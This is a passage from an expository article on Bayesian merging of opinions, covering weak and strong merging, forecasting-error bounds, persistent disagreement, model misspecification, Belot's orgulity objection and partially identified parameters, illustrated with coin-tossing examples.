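This makes weak merging much easier to guarantee over a large class of laws. A prior strongly merges with a coin of fixed bias only if it gives that exact bias positive probability. A single prior can do so for only countably many biases, because at most 100 biases can each have a probability of 1% or more, at most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more, and so on. Ann's uniform prior weakly merges with a coin of any fixed bias.

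Noguchi characterized the collections of laws that a single prior can weakly merge with. He sorts past records into a finite number of classes and asks whether the chance of heads on the next toss depends only on the class. One class is enough for a coin of fixed bias, and four are enough if the chance depends only on the last two tosses. A single prior can weakly merge with every law in a collection if and only if some countable list of such sorting rules approximates each of them as closely as we like, from some point on. One prior can therefore weakly merge with every coin of fixed bias and every law in which the chance of heads depends only on the last $m$ tosses, for every $m$.

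No prior can weakly merge with every law. For any observer, there is a sequence in which each toss lands on whichever side the observer thinks less likely, given the tosses so far, and a law that gives this sequence probability 1. Under that law, the observer never gives the next result more than a 50% chance, so the gap on the next toss never falls below 0.5.

### A limit on the total forecasting error

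Merging theorems usually put no limit on how long agreement takes. If an observer gives the true law positive probability, however, there is a limit on the total error of the next-toss forecasts. Let $w$ be the probability that the observer initially gives the true law $\mu$. Write $\mu_t$ for the true probability that toss $t$ lands heads, given the tosses before it, and $\xi_t$ for the observer's forecast. Then

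$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E_\mu\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac12\ln\frac1w.$$

For $w = 1\%$ the bound is 2.3. Each toss on which the forecast is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such tosses is at most 230. Lowering $w$ to one in a million raises the bound to only 6.9.

The observer's mixture gives the true law weight $w$, so the observer's probability for any record is at least $w$ times the true probability. The likelihood ratio of the true law to the mixture is therefore at most $1/w$, and its logarithm is at most $\ln(1/w)$.

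Next, that logarithm is a sum with one term per toss. Given the earlier tosses, the average of the term for toss $t$ is

$$\mu_t\ln\frac{\mu_t}{\xi_t} + (1-\mu_t)\ln\frac{1-\mu_t}{1-\xi_t},$$

which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average evidence, in nats, that the toss gives against the observer's forecast. These averages are never negative, and their expected total is at most $\ln(1/w)$.

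Finally, a result called Pinsker's inequality shows that the divergence is at least twice the squared error $(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2$. Dividing by two gives the bound.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces this result to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1978 for a predictor that covers every law a computer program can calculate. He gave more weight to laws with shorter programs, so each extra bit of program length raises the bound on total error by only a fixed amount. If the true law is deterministic, the errors needn't be squared, and the probabilities that the observer gives to the wrong result add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$. For example, Frank, who gave 50% to a two-headed coin and spread the rest evenly over the possible biases, gives tails probability $1/(n+2)^2$ after $n$ heads. If the heads never stop, these probabilities add up to 0.645, which is below his bound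 of $\ln 2$, or 0.693.

Bob gave "exactly fair" 50%, so if the coin is fair, the bound on his total squared error is 0.35. Ann has no such bound, because she gave the true law probability 0. Her expected total is 1.87 after 10,000 tosses and grows by about 0.58 with each further tenfold increase in tosses. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* describes the same logarithmic growth for continuous priors in general. Ann's errors shrink toward zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite.

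The total evidence also helps to explain when weak merging becomes strong merging. Huttegger and colleagues show that if the expected total evidence against the observer stays finite, the true law is absolutely continuous with respect to the observer's belief, so the two merge on every event. The evidence against Ann grows like $\frac12 \ln n$. (It also grows without limit against someone who is certain that the slowly fading coin of the last section is fair. That person weakly merges with the truth, since the bias fades to nothing, but never strongly merges.)

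The bound has two limitations. It concerns an average over possible sequences, so an unlucky observer can do worse. For $w=1\%$, the total divergence averages at most 4.6 nats, but *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) constructs a case with two hypotheses in which it exceeds 19 nats with a probability of at least 1%. The bound also depends on averaging over hypotheses. An observer who instead picks the single hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data (minimum description length) still converges, but *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* shows that the total error can be exponentially larger.

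### When the two observers rule out different things

Bob's belief is not absolutely continuous with respect to Ann's, because he gives 50% probability to an event she rules out. Carol and Dan were in a similar position, since she ruled out biases above 1/2 and he didn't. Their whole-future distance is Dan's probability that the bias exceeds 1/2, so it goes to 0 or 1 depending on the coin's bias.

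Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, proved that these are the only two outcomes an observer can expect. Their theorem, the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law, uses the fact that we can split any belief $P$ into two parts relative to any other belief $Q$:

$$P = \delta P^a + (1-\delta)P^s.$$

Here $P^a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, and $P^s$ gives probability 1 to some event to which $Q$ gives probability 0. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of $P$ is compatible with $Q$. Relative to Ann, Bob's $P^a$ is the uniform half of his belief, his $P^s$ is the half on "exactly fair", and his $\delta$ is 1/2. Relative to Bob, Ann's $\delta$ is 1.

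The theorem assumes that $P$ shares evidence with $Q$, which means that every finite record to which $P$ gives positive probability also has positive probability under $Q$. It also assumes that the evidence accumulates and eventually settles every event in question. Then:

> According to $P$, the whole-future distance tends to 0 with probability exactly $\delta$, and tends to 1 with probability exactly $1-\delta$.

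The observer assigns probability 0 to the distance settling at 0.6 or oscillating forever. Setting $\delta = 1$ recovers the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.

Nielsen and Stewart explain the proof as if a coin with bias $\delta$ decided which part of $P$ was right. If $P^a$ is right, then by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem it merges with both $Q$ and $P$, so $P$ and $Q$ merge with each other. If $P^s$ is right, then $P$ merges with $P^s$, which stays at distance 1 from $Q because no evidence can raise a probability from 0 or lower it from 1.

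Both assumptions are needed. Without shared evidence, one observer may see something the other thought impossible, and the second observer then cannot update by Bayes' rule. The assumption that the evidence settles everything rules out parameters that cannot be recovered, such as which of two mints made a coin when their coins are identical.

Like the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the law describes what an observer expects, so it can fail for a coin that the observer gave probability 0. If Carol and Dan watch an exactly fair coin, Dan's probability that the bias exceeds 1/2 never settles. After any large number of tosses it is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Their distance does the same, although both of them were certain beforehand that Dan's probability and their distance would settle.

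Nielsen and Stewart take the law as a reason to doubt that rational people who share evidence must end up agreeing. They relaxed absolute continuity only for events that no finite record can decide, and consensus was no longer guaranteed. They also deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. To require it, we would have to say whose belief the others must be absolutely continuous with respect to. When there are uncountably many possibilities, as with endless tosses, no single belief has every other belief absolutely continuous with respect to it. The philosopher John Earman suggests that shared decisions about what to rule out help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that if we define communities this way, we can no longer ask whether real communities satisfy the condition.

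Their argument against a general guarantee seems right, but "polarization" covers very different situations. Two people who are certain of biases 0.30 and 0.75 are at distance 1 over the whole future, and they disagree by 0.45 about every toss. If the coin is fair, Ann and Bob also end up at distance 1, but their forecasts for the next toss, or the next thousand, become nearly identical. Because the whole-future distance is the same in both cases, a statement that two people will polarize is incomplete unless it gives the horizon over which they disagree.

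### Priors drawn at random

Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, argued that even weak merging, which requires less than strong merging, almost never occurs between two people. They consider two people picked at random from a population and shown the same endless sequence of zeros and ones. Under broad conditions, the probability that their next-toss forecasts converge to each other is zero. Almost surely, their beliefs are also mutually singular, meaning that each person is certain of something that the other rules out.

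They again treat a belief as a list of next-toss probabilities, one for each finite record, so choosing a person at random means choosing such a list at random. The theorem applies if, along each infinite sequence, the randomly drawn forecasts satisfy at least one of two conditions:

- The forecasts don't bunch up. However far along the sequence we look, no very narrow range of values contains a fixed share of the population.
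- A person's forecasts at widely separated times are nearly independent of each other, and the spread of forecasts across the population doesn't shrink to nothing.

The first condition holds in a population where each person is certain that the coin has some fixed bias, and these biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two people drawn from it almost surely believe in different biases, and neither will ever change their mind. The second condition holds, for example, when each person's probability for the next toss, after each record, is either 1/3 or 2/3, as if settled by a separate coin flip. Two such people will keep differing by 1/3 on about half of all tosses.

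The result needs some condition, as the two economists acknowledge, because a population of identical people would agree immediately. Its relevance depends on whether real priors resemble these random draws, and they probably don't. In the second population, a person's forecast after 50 heads in 100 tosses is unrelated to their forecast after 51 heads in 101, whereas anyone with a basic understanding of coins would connect the two.

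Suppose we instead give each person a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, with $a$ and $b$ chosen at random. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, each person's forecast is $(k+a)/(n+a+b)$. As $n$ grows, the spread of these forecasts around the observed share of heads shrinks to zero. Neither of the theorem's conditions holds, so it doesn't apply, and each person is certain that their opinions will strongly merge with each other person's. The choice of people is just as random as before, but they all agree that the coin has a fixed bias and that the tosses are independent given that bias.

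This reply does not undermine Miller and Sanchirico's main point. They criticised theories in which people learn to agree simply by updating rationally, and they wanted economists to replace mild-looking technical assumptions with explicit restrictions on beliefs, based on evidence about how people actually think. All three populations update by Bayes' rule, and the one with Beta priors merges because of an explicit restriction on its beliefs.

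### Uncertain evidence

So far both observers have seen each toss clearly. Suppose instead that they glimpse a coin in poor light and are only fairly confident that it landed heads. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If a glimpse leaves someone 80% confident of heads, their new probability for any event is 0.8 times what it would be if they knew the coin had landed heads, plus 0.2 times what it would be if they knew it had landed tails.

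Sharing evidence of this kind could mean at least two things. Two people might both come away 80% confident of heads, whatever they expected beforehand. Or the glimpse might have the same strength for both, multiplying each person's odds on heads by 4. Someone who started at 50% would then reach 80%, while someone who started at 20% would reach only 50%. In this second case, two people with different starting views still disagree about a toss that has already happened, and they will keep disagreeing unless later evidence bears on that toss.

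Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extended Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence that he calls solid, as in the first reading. Opinions need not merge when the evidence is fluid, as in the second. He concludes that consensus nearly always emerges in some important special cases, but that we can expect lasting rational disagreement in many others. The results of this and the earlier sections therefore depend on an idealisation that is reasonable for coin tosses but less so for much everyday evidence, where people with different priors may also take in different things from the same event.

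### Decisions that need only the next few tosses

Anyone who bets on one toss at a time needs only good next-toss forecasts. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* extends the error bound to such decisions. Suppose each toss brings a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the result and the observer's action, and the observer always takes the action with the lowest expected loss under their own forecast. On each toss, the observer's expected loss may differ from that of someone who knows the true law. The expected sum of the squares of these differences is at most $2\ln(1/w)$, which is 9.2 for $w = 1\%$.

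Hutter also showed, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, that if the informed person's total loss stays bounded, so does the observer's, and that otherwise the ratio of the two totals tends to 1. These guarantees hold without discounting future losses, because the observer's choices don't affect later tosses.

Weak merging is also enough for plans that extend over many tosses if the planner discounts the future. Suppose each payoff counts for 1% less than the one before. Payoffs after the next 1,000 tosses then have only $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, of the total weight, so two people who nearly agree about the next 1,000 tosses will put nearly the same value on any plan. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, Ann's and Bob's probabilities differ by at most about 0.02 for any event that the next 1,000 tosses decide, so their valuations differ by at most about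 2% of the most that a plan could pay.

This changes when the planner is more patient. If each payoff counts for only 0.01% less than the one before, the planner has to look about 100,000 tosses ahead, and over those tosses Ann and Bob assign some event probabilities that differ by 0.51. They would need to see many more tosses before we could be sure that they valued every plan alike. For any fixed rate of discounting, they eventually see enough.

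Game theorists use the same reasoning for players who meet repeatedly. In Kalai and Lehrer's model, each player starts with a belief about how the others will play and updates it during the game. If these beliefs merge with the actual course of play, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. Noguchi points out that strong merging is more than players need, since information about the infinite future is useless to players who discount the future. Later work has mostly used weak merging for this reason. Sandroni (2000) found necessary and sufficient conditions for Bayesian players to eventually reach equilibrium.

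The difference between agreeing about the next toss and agreeing about the whole future matters more when an action now can change what happens much later. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* argues that artificial agents in this position need accurate beliefs about what their actions will lead to, not just about the next observation. With discounting, those beliefs need to be accurate only over a long but finite horizon.

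## Agreeing with each other and being wrong

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem and Doob's theorem both hold almost surely according to the observers' own beliefs. *Essays on Learning and Induction* recounts an objection by the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman that such theorems describe only what Bayesian observers expect of themselves. If the observers' beliefs exclude the true law of the tosses, the observers can come to agree completely on something false, or fail to agree at all even though both were sure they would.

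### A coin that neither observer allows for

Suppose Ann and Bob are both sure that a coin's bias is either 1/3 or 2/3. Ann gives 2/3 a probability of 90%, and Bob gives it 20%. This is the earlier coin of bias $q$ or $1-q$ with $q = 2/3$, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails

$$\text{posterior odds on } 2/3 = \text{prior odds} \times 2^{\,h-t}.$$

Ann's prior odds are 9 and Bob's are 1/4. As before, the whole-future distance is the gap between their probabilities for 2/3.

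| Heads minus tails | Ann's probability for 2/3 | Bob's probability for 2/3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 0.8 |
| −5 | 22.0% | 0.8% | 21.2 |
| 0 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 70.0 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 88.9% | 10.8 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.6% | 0.4 |

Neither rules out anything the other allows, and the tosses reveal which of the two biases is right. Both are therefore certain that their opinions will merge and that they will learn the bias.

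Now suppose the true bias is 0.6. The lead of heads over tails grows by 0.2 per toss on average, so after 100 tosses it is about 20. Bob initially doubted 2/3, but he now gives it odds of about 262,000 to 1 in favor. He and Ann agree about every future event to within a few parts in a million, and both forecast heads with probability 0.667.

An error of 0.067 in the probability for one toss leads to a large error over many tosses. Ann and Bob are 99% sure that the next 1,000 tosses will include at least 634 heads, but the true probability is about 1.5%. If they sell tickets that pay \$1 on tails for 33.3 cents each, the price both think is fair, they lose 6.7 cents per ticket on average.

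The tosses do contain evidence of the mistake. If the bias were 2/3, the chance of 600 or fewer heads in 1,000 tosses would be less than one in 100,000. But Bayes' rule only compares the values that the observers allow, and 600 heads is $2^{200}$ times more probable under 2/3 than under 1/3. Ann and Bob therefore become almost certain that the bias is 2/3, although the record should make them doubt both values.

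If the coin is fair, the lead behaves like the walker on a line in an earlier example and keeps returning to 0 forever. Each time, Ann is back at 90% and Bob at 20%, so they are again 70 points apart.

Between returns the lead is usually large. After 10,000 tosses it averages about 80 in one direction or the other, so Ann and Bob are usually almost certain of the same bias, sometimes 2/3 and sometimes 1/3. Their probabilities differ by more than 10 percentage points only when the lead is between −6 and 5, which has a probability of about 5% after 10,000 tosses and 0.5% after a million. These disagreements become rarer but never stop, although Ann and Bob were both certain that they would stop.

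### Belief settles on the nearest allowed value

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a wrong model ends up confined to the allowed values with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This is the same divergence that appears in the bound on forecasting errors, taken here between the true bias and an allowed one.

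The divergence from a true bias of 0.6 is 0.0097 nats to 2/3 and 0.148 nats to 1/3. Each toss therefore favours 2/3 over 1/3 by 0.139 nats on average, so after 100 tosses the likelihood ratio is typically about a million. The priors make no difference in the long run, as long as they give 2/3 some probability.

Several allowed values can tie for the smallest divergence. The values 1/3 and 2/3, for instance, are both 0.0589 nats from a fair coin. Berk gave an example showing that the posterior need not converge in such cases.

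The value with the smallest divergence from the truth need not be the numerically closest one. Suppose the true bias is 0.10 and an observer allows only 0.01 and 0.20. The value 0.01 is numerically closer, but its divergence is 0.144 nats, against 0.037 for 0.20. Heads come up ten times as often as 0.01 predicts, and each one is strong evidence against it, so the observer becomes certain of 0.20.

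Berk's theorem implies that agreement among people who share a model is poor evidence that they are right. If one allowed value is nearest to the truth, everyone who gives it positive probability will converge on it, even if it is wrong. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result for models with infinitely many dimensions and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates. Economists apply the idea to games, where a player's choices affect what evidence the player sees. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Liang covers, each player holds the allowed beliefs that best fit that evidence.

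### When the prior surrounds the truth and still misses it

Ann and Bob could have avoided their mistake by giving some probability to every interval of biases. This is enough for a coin or for a die with any finite number of faces. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain why it is not enough when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

Suppose someone tosses a coin that has probability 1/4 of heads until it lands heads, reports only the number of tosses, and keeps repeating this. The observer doesn't know how the numbers are produced, so the parameter is the whole list of probabilities for 1, 2, 3 and so on. A neighbourhood of the true list contains all the lists whose first $k$ probabilities are close enough to the true ones, for some $k$. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that gives every neighbourhood of the true list positive probability,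 but whose posterior almost surely converges to the list for a coin that has probability 3/4 of heads.

A simple prior of this kind shows how this can happen. It gives half the probability to the false list, the one for a coin of bias 3/4, and divides the other half among lists $L_1, L_2, \dots$, where $L_j$ is the true list cut off after the number $j$ and rescaled. The weight of $L_j$ is proportional to $e^{-4^j}$, which is tiny but positive. Every neighbourhood of the true list contains some $L_j$ and so has positive probability.

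Observing a number $m$ rules out every $L_j$ with $j$ less than $m$. Each observation favors the surviving lists over the false one by 2.2 nats on average, or 220 nats after 100 observations. But the largest number seen by then is usually 13 or more, and the prior favored the false list over the surviving lists by at least 67 million nats. As more numbers come in, this prior advantage grows faster than the evidence against the false list, so the observer becomes certain of the false list.

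Doob's theorem allows this because the prior gives the true list probability 0, so the true list can be an exception. It is one here, although a coin with an ordinary smooth prior had no exceptions.

Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's, so the two examined a prior that a practising Bayesian had proposed. An analyst measures a quantity many times, and each reading is the true value plus a random error. The analyst knows only that the errors are symmetric about 0. The prior for the true value is a bell curve. The prior for the shape of the errors is a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of spreading belief over unknown distributions, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve.

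For some error distributions with three peaks, this analyst's estimate does not converge. In large samples, it is off by roughly the same amount $\gamma$ each time, and is about equally likely to be above or below the true value. The mean or median of the readings would converge to the true value.

The cause is a tie, as with the fair coin. In these cases the analyst in effect treats the errors as Cauchy, so belief concentrates on the values of $\theta$ that minimise the average of $\ln(1+(X-\theta)^2)$ over the readings $X$. Suppose the true value is 0 and each error is equally likely to be $+2$ or $-2$. The average is then lowest at $\theta = \pm\sqrt3$, about $\pm 1.73$, and has a local peak at the true value. Diaconis and Freedman's three-peaked distributions are smoothed versions of this case.

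When there are infinitely many outcomes, the posterior fails to converge on the true parameter for most combinations of prior and true parameter, in a topological sense of "most". A later paper, *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, describes inconsistency in infinite dimensions as "the rule rather than the exception". However, some priors lead to convergence whichever parameter value is true, and any prior can be approximated as closely as we like by one of these.

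How much this matters depends on how seriously someone takes their prior. Diaconis and Freedman think a statistician with a sharply defined prior should use it and ignore failures that have prior probability 0. But most people have only a rough opinion and choose the details for mathematical convenience. In problems with many dimensions, those details can matter so much that "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". Diaconis and Freedman suggest inventing data before adopting a prior and checking whether the resulting posterior seems reasonable. Ann and Bob could have caught their mistake by imagining 600 heads in 1,000 tosses.

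Diaconis and Freedman also show how learning is connected to merging when observers agree on what each parameter value implies for the data. Under mild continuity conditions, one observer's prior leads to the true value, whatever that value is, if and only if every other observer, whatever their prior, is certain that the two of them will merge. For coins, this means weak merging. Ann fails this test despite her confidence that she will learn the bias, because someone who is sure that the bias is 0.6 is also sure that she will settle on 2/3.

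### Is it arrogant to be certain of converging?

Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that exceptions of probability 0 are a problem even for someone with a sharply defined prior. In one of his problems, an observer watches an endless sequence of heads and tails and judges whether it is periodic, meaning that a finite pattern repeats forever. The observer succeeds if, from some point on, their probability for "periodic" stays on the correct side of one half.

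Kate uses a prior from Weatherson's *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (2016). She gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin, which almost surely produces no periodic sequence. She gives the other 1/2 to periodic sequences, which are generated by drawing a pattern of tosses and repeating it forever. Each pattern of $n$ tosses is drawn with probability $4^{-n}$.

If the first six tosses alternate between heads and tails, Kate is 81% sure that the sequence is periodic. If the seventh is a tail instead of the expected head, her probability drops to 1.5%. If those seven tosses then occur twice more in the same order, she becomes 99.2% sure that the sequence is periodic, and one more toss that breaks the pattern lowers her probability to about one in two million. Someone who chose the tosses could keep Kate changing her mind forever. Belot says that such a sequence flummoxes her.

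Belot calls a prior open-minded if, after any record, some continuation would bring the probability of "periodic" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. He proves that every open-minded prior fails on typical sequences. To define "typical", suppose two players take turns extending the record by as many tosses as they like. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can always force the resulting sequence into it. On every turn, the second player can repeat the whole record twice and then break the pattern, which produces a sequence that flummoxes Kate. The set of sequences that flummox her is therefore typical, but she gives it probability 0.

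Priors that are not open-minded also fail on infinitely many sequences, and for any finite record, some of these sequences begin with it. Moving a little probability onto some of the sequences where a prior fails helps with those but can create new failures on others.

Belot objects that Kate has to be certain of success, not that she fails, since any open-minded method, Bayesian or not, would fail on typical sequences. She can't coherently think that her method is good but might never lead her to the truth. If someone asked her whether a tossed coin was a nickel or a dime, she could admit that she might never find out. But she must be as confident about the periodic problem as she is about learning a coin's bias, which is far easier.

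Belot considers two replies. The first dismisses the failures as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that the world is an illusion. He answers that the tosses eventually refute every false hypothesis about the sequence, which is not true of sceptical fantasies. The second is to ban open-minded priors, but someone could reasonably wonder whether the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion is periodic or chaotic without thinking that any finite record must settle the question.

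### Testing the replies

Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry mostly disappears if we consider learning from a large but finite number of observations. Kate's case supports him. Weatherson proves that after $2k$ tosses, for $k$ of at least 2, Kate favours "periodic" exactly when some pattern of at most $k$ tosses fits the whole record. A fair coin produces such a record with probability at most $2^{1-k}$, and a periodic sequence needs a pattern longer than $k$ tosses with probability at most $2^{-k}$. So the probability that she favours the wrong hypothesis after $2k$ tosses is never 0, but it is at most $1.5 \times 2^{-k}$, or about 0.15% after 20 tosses.

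So Kate can be modest about every judgement she will actually make. The 0.15% figure seems to measure the practical worry correctly, but it comes from the same prior that Belot questions. If she suspected that somebody was choosing the tosses to fool her, she would need a different prior and would get a higher figure.

Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that Belot's topological standard, which relies on typicality, is self-defeating because it would require extreme opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. In the game, the second player can use each turn to add enough heads to push the share of heads above 99%, then enough tails to push it below 1%. Typical sequences therefore have no long-run share of heads. Every coin of fixed bias gives such sequences probability 0, so if we took typicality as a guide to what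 is plausible, we would have to doubt that coins have long-run frequencies.

This is a good reason not to treat typical sequences as probable. Nielsen and Stewart reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019) that the criticism attributes too strong a demand to Belot. He needs to claim only that a rational person *may* doubt their own eventual success, which the convergence theorems rule out. He doesn't need to claim that rational people must give typical sets positive probability, and he points out himself that every prior gives some typical set probability 0.

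In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando narrows the dispute by asking which questions lead to failure. For several natural classes of questions, convergence to the truth is typical. One example is whether heads will ever come up, since a typical sequence contains a head and the first one settles the question. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which convergence is not typical, so Belot's problem remains for those.

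Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the theorems which forbid doubt assume countable additivity. A Bayesian who rejects it can doubt, to any degree, that their opinions will converge to the truth. For example, Henry has a coin that might at some point start landing tails every time. He knows in advance that no finite record of tosses will change his probability of 1/2 for heads coming up infinitely often, so he is certain that this opinion will never converge to the truth.

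Nielsen and Stewart successfully extend Elga's reply to answer their stronger version of Belot's argument. But the general guarantee of merging holds only for observers who expect to learn the truth about every event, so a humble observer has to give it up. Anyone who uses merging to answer the complaint about subjectivity therefore has to accept the certainty that Belot dislikes.

Weatherson keeps countable additivity but represents a person's opinion by a set of probability laws instead of one. The person succeeds only if, from some moment on, every law in the set is on the correct side of one half. In his construction, each law gives half its weight to Kate's prior and spreads the other half, in its own way, over a list of sequences that flummox her. Each sequence on the list gets no weight from some law in the set. If the tosses follow that sequence, this law keeps swinging back and forth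 as Kate's prior does, so the set as a whole never settles. But every law gives probability 1/2 to the tosses following some sequence on the list, so the person thinks failure at least 50% likely while remaining open-minded.

Weatherson admits that nobody sensible would hold this opinion. It is modest about only one question, and it stops being modest once a pattern has occurred twice and started a third time. It does prove, as he intends, that modesty and open-mindedness are compatible. But the proof depends on counting a set of laws as modest even if each law in it is overconfident. Someone who sees the laws as competing alternatives will notice that each one still gives probability 1 to its own success.

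### Naming the sequences on which opinions converge

Another approach is to drop "almost surely" from the theorems and say exactly when convergence happens. *Essays on Learning and Induction* finds that a Bayesian's opinions converge without exception if and only if the prior probabilities of the records they see stay above some positive number. Frank meets this condition if every toss lands heads, because he gave the two-headed coin probability 1/2. Ann, who allows only 1/3 and 2/3, never meets it, because her probability for any record of $n$ tosses is at most $(2/3)^n$. No prior can meet it on more than countably many infinite sequences of tosses.

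The theory of algorithmic randomness gives a larger set. Roughly, a sequence is random for a given law if it passes every test for that law that a computer could run. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando used merging to characterise such sequences in the 2025 work described earlier. The set of exceptions is then definite rather than unspecified, but it still depends on the observer's own law. A sequence from a coin of bias 0.6 is not random for Ann, because counting heads shows that their long-run share is neither 1/3 nor 2/3.

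Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, gives a next-toss version of the result about discredited forecasters described earlier, and it holds on every sequence of tosses. Each forecaster again faces a bettor. Suppose one forecaster always gives heads probability 2/3 and the other always gives it 1/3. The bettor against the first multiplies their money by 0.75 on heads and 1.5 on tails, which is a fair bet at that forecaster's odds. The bettor against the second multiplies theirs by 1.5 on heads and 0.75 on tails.

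However the coin lands, each toss multiplies the product of the two fortunes by $0.75 \times 1.5 = 9/8$. After 100 tosses, the product is about 130,000 times its starting value, so at least one bettor has multiplied their money by 360 or more. In general, each toss multiplies the product by $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the affinity between the two forecasts, the measure that Kakutani's test uses. If the forecasts don't come together fast enough, the product grows without limit, and at least one bettor becomes infinitely rich. This requires only that neither forecaster rules out a result that the other thinks possible.

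If the coin is fair, the 70-point gap between Ann's and Bob's forecasts keeps recurring, so the bettors are sure to discredit at least one forecaster. If the bias is 0.6, the forecasts converge so quickly that the product stays bounded, and comparing them exposes no error. A third forecaster who says 0.6 would expose the error. Someone who trusted that forecast and bet against Ann at her odds would gain 0.0097 nats per toss on average, which typically multiplies the stake by about 16,500 over 1,000 tosses.

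## How much disagreement about the parameter can outlast unlimited shared evidence

The observers in the last section went wrong because they had ruled out the true law of the tosses. With the two mints, Ann and Bob ruled out nothing and still ended far apart about the mint, but neither could have expected to learn much about it, since even the complete sequence is weak evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues proved in 2016 that even two people who are each almost certain of learning the parameter can expect to disagree about it forever, and that a very small doubt about what the evidence means can be enough to cause this.

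### Signals of uncertain meaning

The parameter is the state of the world, which is either A or B. Observers watch an endless public sequence of signals, each either $a$ or $b$. For example, the state might be whether a drug works, and the signals might be the results of successive trials. Given the state, the signals are independent, and $a$ appears with a fixed frequency.

In what Acemoglu and colleagues call the standard model, each observer is certain how often $a$ appears in each state. The earlier coin of bias $q$ or $1-q$ is an example, where the observers learned the state and came to agree about it. Now suppose that each observer is unsure of these frequencies. An observer has a density $f_A(p)$ for the frequency of $a$ if the state is A, and another, $f_B(p)$, if the state is B. Both densities are finite and positive at every frequency from 0 to 1.

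Ann and Bob may have different densities and different priors on the state, but neither rules out any long-run frequency. Their laws for the signals are therefore mutually absolutely continuous, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies. Their whole-future distance goes to 0, and both learn the long-run frequency $\rho$ of $a$.

The state is harder, because every value of $\rho$ can occur in either state. If an observer gives A the prior probability $\pi$, then after $k$ signals of $a$ in $n$,

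$$\text{posterior odds on A} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k} f_A(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k} f_B(p)\,dp}.$$

To find the limit, divide the top and bottom integrals by $\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp$. The top becomes the average of $f_A$ under the posterior of someone who began with an even spread over all frequencies. That posterior concentrates on $\rho$, so the average tends to $f_A(\rho)$, and the bottom tends to $f_B(\rho)$ in the same way. Hence

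$$\text{limiting odds on A} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{f_A(\rho)}{f_B(\rho)}.$$

This rule gave the factor of 1.2 for the mints. In the two-part form of belief, it gives the observer's opinion about the parameter given the complete sequence. Both densities are positive and finite, so the factor is never zero or infinite, and no observer becomes certain of the state. If Ann and Bob have the same densities but different priors, they can't end up agreeing, just as with the mints.

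Statisticians call such a parameter partially identified. Here even unlimited data leave two possibilities open, "state A with frequency $\rho$" and "state B with frequency $\rho$".

### Each expects to learn, and expects the other not to

None of this implies that the lasting disagreement is large. Acemoglu and colleagues show that it can be, using an example that is easy to follow with numbers.

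Ann expects $a$ to appear about 70% of the time in state A and 30% in state B. Bob expects 80% and 20%. For each state, both put 99% of their belief in a window of width 0.05 around the frequency they expect and spread the other 1% evenly from 0 to 1. The density is then $0.99/0.05 + 0.01 = 19.81$ inside the window and 0.01 outside it. Ann's prior probability for state A is 0.3 and Bob's is 0.6.

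Suppose the long-run frequency is 0.7. Ann's density at 0.7 is 19.81 if the state is A and 0.01 if it is B, a ratio of 1,981. Her odds on A rise from 0.43 to 849, so her probability of A ends at 0.999. For Bob, 0.7 is outside both windows. His density is 0.01 in either state, so the ratio is 1 and his probability of A stays at 0.6. He concludes that the signals don't work the way he thought and give no evidence about the state.

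| Long-run frequency of $a$ | Ann's limiting probability for A | Bob's limiting probability for A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.0002 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.9997 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.0008 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, or any other value outside all the windows | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.30 |

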